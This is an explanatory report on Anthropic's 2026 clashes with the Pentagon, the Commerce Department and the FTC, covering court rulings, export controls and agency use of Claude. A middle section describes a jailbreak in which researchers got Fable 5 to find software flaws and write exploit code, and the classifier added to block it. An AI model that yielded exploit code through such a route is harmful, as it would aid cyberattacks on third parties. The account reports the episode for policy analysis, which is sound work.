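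The ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested. That would be an odd effect of a decision that found no punishment of speech, but a company's lawyers must consider the risk of another designation as well as the chance of eventually winning in court.

### The petition for a rehearing

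On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. The petition challenges the majority's views on the statute, notice, due process and free speech. On notice, the company argues that Hegseth justified the urgent route "in a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority should not have treated the error as harmless.

A rehearing *en banc* needs the votes of a majority of the active judges. The court reserves it for cases that conflict with existing precedent or raise "questions of exceptional importance", and usually grants only a handful a year. Anthropic claims both grounds. The conflict with Lin's judgment is weak support by itself, because she is a trial judge and the D.C. Circuit does not have to follow her rulings. The due process argument looks stronger, because Anthropic can cite the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. The statutory argument supports the importance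 ground, because the majority's definition applies to every federal agency and to almost every company that sells technology to one.

Fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic before the ruling, among them 149 former judges, retired military leaders and the American Civil Liberties Union. Only Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed one for the government. A week after the petition, the former CIA director and defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The former officials' support helps Anthropic by weakening the suggestion that everyone with military experience shares Hegseth's view of the risk, but it does little to help the judges decide what "manipulate" means.

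The petition was still pending on 15 November, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the plan to name national champions, and on 20 November, when Morse wrote in Lawfare that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

The full court has overruled its own panels in such cases three times in eight years, but that is a weak basis for a forecast. A proper estimate would also count the rulings for the executive that the full court left in place. Anthropic has some further hope because Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, while Trump appointed both judges in the panel's majority. Party is an imperfect guide, though, since Henderson, the one judge who sided with Anthropic, is also a Republican appointee.

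Even a successful petition would not bring Claude back at once. The D.C. Circuit normally cancels the panel's judgment when it agrees to rehear a case, but the exclusion is Hegseth's own act and would remain in force until the judges suspended it or set it aside. They had already declined to suspend it in April. The full court could also rule for Anthropic on the missing notice alone. Hegseth could then give the company its 30 days and exclude Claude again.

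## How the White House and other agencies treated Anthropic from June to November 2026

Hegseth's exclusion of Claude applied only to the Pentagon, but in June 2026 Anthropic also clashed with the Commerce Department. On 9 June the company released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later Commerce ordered it to keep foreigners from using either one, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody. Commerce lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, and by September Lutnick was saying publicly that he trusted the company. The Pentagon did not change its position during this period.

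### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use and gave it strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

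Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

For this purpose, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled the two models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

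Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to an article in Just Security. This was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

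### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing which provisions Lutnick had cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found one of them odd. It concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick had restricted foreigners of every nationality and had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits more closely but does not settle whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

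Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign Anthropic engineer who works directly with the model's weights probably receives the technology. An ordinary customer only types questions and gets answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce's past practice favours treating the customer differently. The department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it wrote that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it.

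Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to Claude. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled programmer can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it is also a better argument for watching heavy users than for cutting off everyone with a foreign passport.

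Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article written before the letter became public, was somewhat less critical of the government. He thought the legal framework, unlike the supply chain designation, was at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But he doubted that remote use of a model was in itself an export. Export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

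Lutnick's letter also does not fit the argument about answers, because it restricted the two models by name and did not mention particular outputs. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the last controls.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick did not describe the security concern in his letter. It was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards through prompting. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little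 reason to exaggerate the problem.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

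In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer made a more general case for acting quickly. The lawyer argued that if officials believe foreigners can unlock a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because Commerce can restore access to a model after two weeks but cannot recall an attack tool that somebody has already built with it.

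Anthropic denied that the finding was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, reported that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which programmers do every day. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's older and less capable models), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

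If a Chinese model could already write the same code, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners protected very little. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so the government could check the results. The tests are less useful for judging Commerce's decision on 12 June, because officials had learned that somebody could get past the safeguards on an unusually capable model and could not yet know whether the same method would expose something worse.

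#### The critics

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the order in *The Fable Fiasco*. It pointed out that the technique also worked on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI faced no similar controls. It also said the order conflicted with Trump's own policy. On 2 June he had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set a 30-day review window for new models and ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance. Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on one company, with no notice and no published criteria.

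R Street also objected that Washington had shown it could cut off an American model overnight without explaining why, and that foreign governments would conclude they needed their own AI. The timing was awkward for Commerce, whose export programme was taking applications until 30 June. A foreign ministry considering a package that included Claude had just seen the two newest versions become unavailable, though it could still have used the older ones.

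The complaint about unequal treatment weakened somewhat before the end of June. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, that by 27 June OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model. The government evidently wanted more control over the most capable models in general. Still, OpenAI had consented, while the government gave Anthropic an order after its models were already on sale.

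### The lifting of the controls and Anthropic's commitments

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He listed them in an annex to his letter, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reuters saw the letter, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

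Mythos 5 came back first, though it had fewer safeguards. Commerce could name every organisation that would have it, which it could not do for a product sold to the public.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve" even though Fable 5 had needed no approval under Trump's order of 2 June.

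By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

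If the old safeguards were so strong, a worldwide shutdown was a drastic response to one gap in them. But the government got the gap closed within 18 days, after Anthropic, according to Sacks, had declined to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic also announced a set of commitments to the government:

- It would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and lend them technical staff for testing.
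- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Neither side published a formal bargain, so the timing is the main reason to think that Anthropic offered these commitments in return for its models. Some of the commitments extended testing arrangements that were nearly two years old. None of them mentions autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so Anthropic got its models back without publicly giving up its bans on those two uses, which had caused its dispute with the Pentagon.

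Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. With a shared scale in June, Commerce and Anthropic might have had a more useful argument than the one over whether the jailbreak was a "cyber weapon" or a routine request.

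Anthropic had commercial reasons to make peace. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed for a stock market listing. Bove noted that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of the government switching off the company's models again, could obstruct the listing. He called the result an "uneasy truce".

Cooperation was also consistent with what Anthropic had been asking for. In an essay that month, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June the company objected that Commerce had used such a power without a transparent process set out in law.

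### What Trump and Lutnick said about the company

Trump changed his tone while the Commerce order was still fully in force. In an Axios interview aired on 19 June, he said he no longer regarded Anthropic as a national security threat because the company had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). He also signalled that he might ease the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump had met Amodei at the G7 summit in France that week, which may have helped. Commerce began to relax the order seven days after the interview.

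Trump did not cancel his February instruction that every agency stop using Anthropic's technology, and government lawyers were still defending it before Judge Lin six weeks after the interview. Hegseth did not withdraw the Pentagon's finding either. The remark probably reflected the president's mood, but it did not change Anthropic's legal position.

Lutnick spoke more warmly in September. In an interview recorded on 1 September and published the next day, Mike Allen of Axios asked him whether he trusted Amodei. Lutnick answered about the company instead: "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He based that trust on Anthropic's compliance but did not say which requests it had met. He probably meant the jailbreak fix and the promises of June, since Anthropic had not done what the Pentagon asked.

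That may reflect a change in who spoke for Anthropic. Tom Brown, another of its founders, had several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, during the June dispute. Curi calls him instrumental in repairing the relationship and reports that personality differences had made the clash worse. On 2 September Lutnick introduced Brown to G20 ministers at a meeting in North Carolina. Brown praised a Trump post in favour of data centres and mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge on electricity bills.

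Brown's remarks, which were not about Claude's safety, suggest that the company was also regaining favour in the usual way, by publicly supporting the administration where the two agreed. Lutnick gave his assurance five days after Lin's judgment against the government, but he did not cite the judgment as a reason in the published remarks.

### Who in government used Claude by November

#### The Pentagon

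The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than it had planned. On 10 September, eight days after the Pentagon's deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that all the work on Maven Smart System, the Palantir software the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier. OpenAI's and xAI's models had replaced Claude for many users.

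The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of that month, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official said that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integrating it is painful.

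Michael had called the move "great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had written the memorandum against Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge, and he offered no measurements.

Another official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent anonymously that they get as much done at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This is not a fair comparison of models either, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email.

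#### The National Security Agency

The Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had reportedly begun using an earlier Mythos model in April. In June the news site Nextgov/FCW ran the headline "Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute". The headline also appears beside the article *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

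The headline connects the loss with the Pentagon's designation, but Anthropic had also switched off Mythos 5 for all customers that month because of the Commerce order. "Parts" suggests that other sections of the NSA kept the model or expected to get it back, though it is unclear whether any still had it in November. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, which would include the NSA if officials meant the whole department. But intelligence agencies seldom discuss their tools, and the designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its systems without saying much about exceptions.

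#### Civilian agencies

How civilian agencies treated Anthropic is harder to establish. Lin's rulings allowed agencies that had dropped Claude after Trump's February order to resume using it, but did not require them to. Lutnick's June list for Mythos 5 included some federal agencies, so the government was again allowing some agencies to use Anthropic's most powerful model while the Pentagon was removing the company's products.

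Other offices worked with Anthropic but did not necessarily use Claude themselves. The company says it dealt closely with the Treasury, Commerce, the national cyber director's office, the White House science office and national security agencies while the administration prepared the 2 June order. Commerce's testing centre then examined Fable 5. These contacts show that officials valued Anthropic's knowledge of AI security. They are weaker evidence of how many civil servants had access to Claude, since a department can test a model or take its maker's advice and still buy from another company.

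### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

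Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

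The FTC inquiry does not seem to be another attack on Anthropic by the administration. OpenAI, which had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, also received a subpoena. The commission is asking whether companies treated consumers unfairly or misled them, and it could find fault with Anthropic on those grounds even if every other agency fully trusted the company. Still, the FTC is not well insulated from the White House, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

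### No settlement with the Pentagon

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon announced settlement talks between June and November. The last negotiations on record ended on 4 March.

Hegseth showed no interest in reopening them. When Commerce restricted the two models in June, he celebrated and wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever". He added that every passing day proved this had been the right move.

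Michael was calmer in September but conceded nothing. He accused Anthropic of shopping for a favourable court in California, called the Washington case the more important one and insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes so often. That is a good reason not to depend on Claude again, but by itself it would favour keeping Anthropic as one of several suppliers, so Michael needed the security finding to justify excluding the company.

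The Pentagon had less reason to compromise after the appeals court ruled in its favour on 25 September and, within about two weeks, it no longer used Anthropic's product. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, as Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The two sides could still negotiate in private while the petition was pending, but any settlement would have to address the "any lawful use" term, and neither side had publicly changed its position on that since February.

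## Whether export support contradicts the security exclusion

In November 2026 the US government was recommending Claude to foreign buyers while keeping it out of the Pentagon's systems as a risk to national security. Somebody who thinks the government is contradicting itself could argue as follows:

1. Commerce reviews the national security aspects of an export package before designating it.
2. It must consult the Secretary of War, whose department excluded Claude.
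3. It designated two packages that name Anthropic as a partner, presumably as the supplier of Claude.
4. By doing so, the government declared Claude safe to rely on.
5. The Pentagon has declared Claude a danger to national security.

The review, the duty to consult and the two packages are documented. It is less clear that designation amounts to a finding that Claude is safe, or that the Pentagon considers Claude dangerous everywhere. Export support and the security exclusion contradict each other only if they are judgements on the same question.

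### What Commerce approved

Commerce asks whether selling a whole package abroad would serve the American national interest. Applicants had to identify their foreign competition in each target market and explain how their offer would advance American interests there, according to *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (Swanson, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between AMD's package and a Chinese one to summarise patient records. Commerce can conclude that the United States gains if the ministry picks AMD's without deciding whether Claude should help the US Air Force choose targets.

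The government has other procedures for approving products for its own use, and Claude had passed some of them. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon cleared Claude under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for certifying cloud services. According to Lin's August judgment, the clearance was at the highest levels for unclassified work. It certified Claude for use with government data, which an export designation does not do. If the Pentagon's finding conflicts with any official endorsement, it is more likely to be this clearance than the export designation, because the Pentagon helped grant the clearance nine months before excluding Claude.

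Still, Commerce can hardly have thought that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own models. Cybersecurity is one of its criteria, and a sabotaged product would ruin the programme's reputation with any buyer who discovered it. Lutnick's September remark, "We trust Anthropic", is more direct evidence of his opinion. A day after Axios published it, Michael wrote on X that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Curi (2026) concluded in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

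The government did contradict itself about whether it could trust Anthropic. In the California case, it argued that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". The Justice Department was arguing for all the defendants, including Lutnick, who by September was publicly saying the opposite. This contradiction is plainer than anything in the export list, but it is between officials' statements and does not invalidate either department's legal act.

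### What the duty to consult proves

Trump's order requires Lutnick to consult Hegseth but leaves the decision to Lutnick. Neither department appears to have published the Pentagon's view of the two packages. The Pentagon need not have changed its mind about Claude. Hegseth may have objected and been overruled, his staff may have had no opinion because the products would run on other people's computers, or Commerce may have asked them very little.

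The argument would be much stronger if Hegseth, who signed the finding, had also approved the packages, because he would then have accepted that selling Claude abroad was good for the country. He could reply that the two decisions concerned different users, but he would have to explain why a product he considered open to manipulation was good enough for a friendly government.

### What the Pentagon found

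The D.C. Circuit upheld a finding about the use of Claude in "the Department's information systems". The 2018 law lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. In its April order, reproduced in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court located the risk in "procuring AI goods or services from Anthropic". A foreign ministry that buys Claude is not procuring anything for the Pentagon, and this law gives Hegseth no power over the sale.

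The reason for the exclusion was also largely peculiar to the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused a contract term that the department considered essential, a holding reported in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). A foreign education ministry that wants help with lesson plans does not need Claude for autonomous weapons, so the refusal does not affect it. The Pentagon can therefore reject Claude while the government helps Anthropic sell it to civilian customers abroad.

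But the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk, which goes further than finding its product unsuitable. The majority in Washington agreed that the company might "manipulate" future versions of Claude by training them to refuse tasks. A foreign government could have the same worry.

### A foreign buyer's reasons to worry

In his brief for the government, Thayer argued that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access to critical technology" can be a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This argument also applies to foreign and civilian customers. At the May hearing, Katsas said that everyone knew the Pentagon would need another model within three months, and that AI by then would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A foreign tax authority that buys Claude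 will also want the newer versions, which Anthropic will have trained too. It will probably find them harder to check, because few such offices could test a model as the Pentagon does.

A competitor could therefore quote the D.C. Circuit to a customer considering Claude. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned in April that the dispute was creating "substantial business uncertainty" while American companies were competing with foreign ones to lead in AI, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

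However, a ministry that took the worry seriously would have to avoid OpenAI's models too, because, as the government conceded, Claude itself is no riskier than its rivals. Anthropic differed in refusing the Pentagon's term, and that might even help it abroad. When Panetta and other former security officials asked for a rehearing in October, the supporting briefs argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI, Law360 reported. A foreign government that suspects American companies of doing whatever Washington asks might well prefer one that refused. But the refusal should give that government only limited comfort, because the ban on mass surveillance that Anthropic defended protects only Americans, and the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

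Foreign customers have lost access to Anthropic's newest models once, when Commerce restricted them for almost three weeks in June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay on the website Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. This suggests that another shutdown might also be short, but does not make one less likely. A ministry worried about losing access to Claude has more reason to worry about Commerce, which now promotes the packages, than about Anthropic.

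The Pentagon's reasoning also applies to foreign buyers, so an American official who accepts it cannot honestly tell them that they don't face the same risk. But Commerce is promoting American interests, not buying on anyone's behalf. An official could consistently believe that every customer of Anthropic becomes somewhat dependent on it and still prefer foreign governments to depend on an American company than on a Chinese one, although that would make a poor sales pitch.

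### The chip rule of the same week

Commerce was both promoting and restricting American chips that week. The Bureau of Industry and Security released the new rule on advanced chips on Sunday 15 November, the day of the *Journal*'s report. On Monday, the bureau filed the rule for public inspection and Commerce designated the 33 packages. The rule took effect on Thursday.

The rule is meant to close a gap in the controls on China. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips could rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.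 The threshold is a processing performance score of 12 million, roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

AMD and Nvidia both make chips of the kind the rule covers. The *Journal* named Nvidia as a national champion, though its role in the 33 packages is unclear. AMD leads the alliance that includes Anthropic. On the same Monday, Commerce offered AMD's products worldwide and moved to keep its best chips from some customers who wanted them. The department presents these as joint aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while preventing uses that threaten national security.

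The pressure for the rule may have come from outside Commerce. The bureau's release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which reads almost like a disclaimer. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. An administration can evidently help a company in one way and restrict it in another without deciding on a single attitude towards it.

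The chip rule only partly supports the government's position, because the danger it addresses comes from the buyer. Commerce can promote sales of AMD chips to a Texas hospital and license or refuse sales to a data centre that serves the Chinese army. In the Pentagon's view, the danger with Claude comes from the seller, Anthropic, so Commerce can't remove it by choosing customers carefully. To justify promoting a supplier that one department distrusts, the government has to argue that an ordinary ministry needs less from Claude than the Pentagon does.

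The rule also formally removed a category of export controls for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. On paper, Commerce tightened the rules for AMD's products that week and loosened them for Anthropic's, but its June order had shown that it could restrict a model without that category.

### Whether the listing could help Anthropic in court

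Anthropic's lawyers could tell the judges in Washington that the government now promotes the product it calls a danger. The point would probably carry little direct weight, because judges reviewing an agency's decision normally ask whether the evidence the agency had at the time could support it. Hegseth signed his finding on 3 March and refused to reconsider it on 3 June. Commerce designated the packages on 16 November, so he could not have considered the designations in either decision. They also came from another department, acting under an executive order with a different purpose.

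The stage of the case is another obstacle. Anthropic filed its petition a month before the listing, and it has to persuade the full court that the panel got the law wrong. Lawyers may write to the judges about a new legal authority, as Anthropic's did in August, but a list of export packages is not one. The list might still affect how seriously some judges take the alleged danger, though Henderson had already called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, Axios reported.

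No lawyer or commentator appears to have published an argument by late November that the listing changes the case. Morse, writing four days after Commerce released the list, based his forecast of a rehearing on the court's past reversals. Calvert (2026) made a related criticism in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published in September by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Calvert argued that Lin's judgment illustrated the problems officials cause with flimsy claims that a business threatens national security. The listing makes this criticism more persuasive politically, but Calvert was writing about the California case, and eight days later the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon.

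#### When judges look beyond the record

Judges may admit outside evidence to help them understand a technical subject. Lin used a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, to learn how the Pentagon tests and deploys Claude. The export list would not help a judge in this way.

A court may also admit evidence that an agency acted in bad faith, for example by hiding its real reason. Lin considered Michael's optimistic email to Amodei of 4 March because Michael had described the company as an unacceptable threat two days earlier. The email was revealing because the same official had written both statements. The listing is much weaker evidence of what Hegseth believed, since Lutnick was responsible for it and more than eight months had passed.

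Anthropic can make the most use of the government's later conduct in its constitutional claims. Lin held that she could consider evidence outside the agency's record on those claims, and she gave weight to how the government behaved after the exclusion, including the White House's talks with Anthropic about Mythos in April. She cited news reports that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA had begun deploying it. She counted the White House talks among actions "inconsistent with any genuine belief that Anthropic is an adversary", and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the collaboration.

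Anthropic could cite the listing as more evidence of the same kind, but it is weaker than an agency's use of Mythos. An agency that runs Mythos is trusting Anthropic with its own systems, whereas Commerce was recommending Claude for other people's. The listing also doesn't rebut the Washington majority's view that the refused contract term, not speech, caused the exclusion, because Lutnick's decision in November is no evidence of Hegseth's motive in March.

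The government might even cite the listing as evidence that Anthropic has suffered little harm. It made that argument in California about the company's growth, and it could now add that Commerce was helping the company sell abroad. Anthropic could reply, as Judge Lin did about the growth, that her court had blocked the measures by then.

The listing would matter more if Hegseth had to make a new decision. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, and the full court in Washington could still set aside the other designation for lack of notice. If the Pentagon then tried again, Anthropic could put the two export packages and Lutnick's statement in the record by submitting them before Hegseth decided. He could disagree with Commerce, but courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. He would therefore be wise to explain why Claude was too risky for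 the Pentagon when another department had found that exporting it served the national interest.
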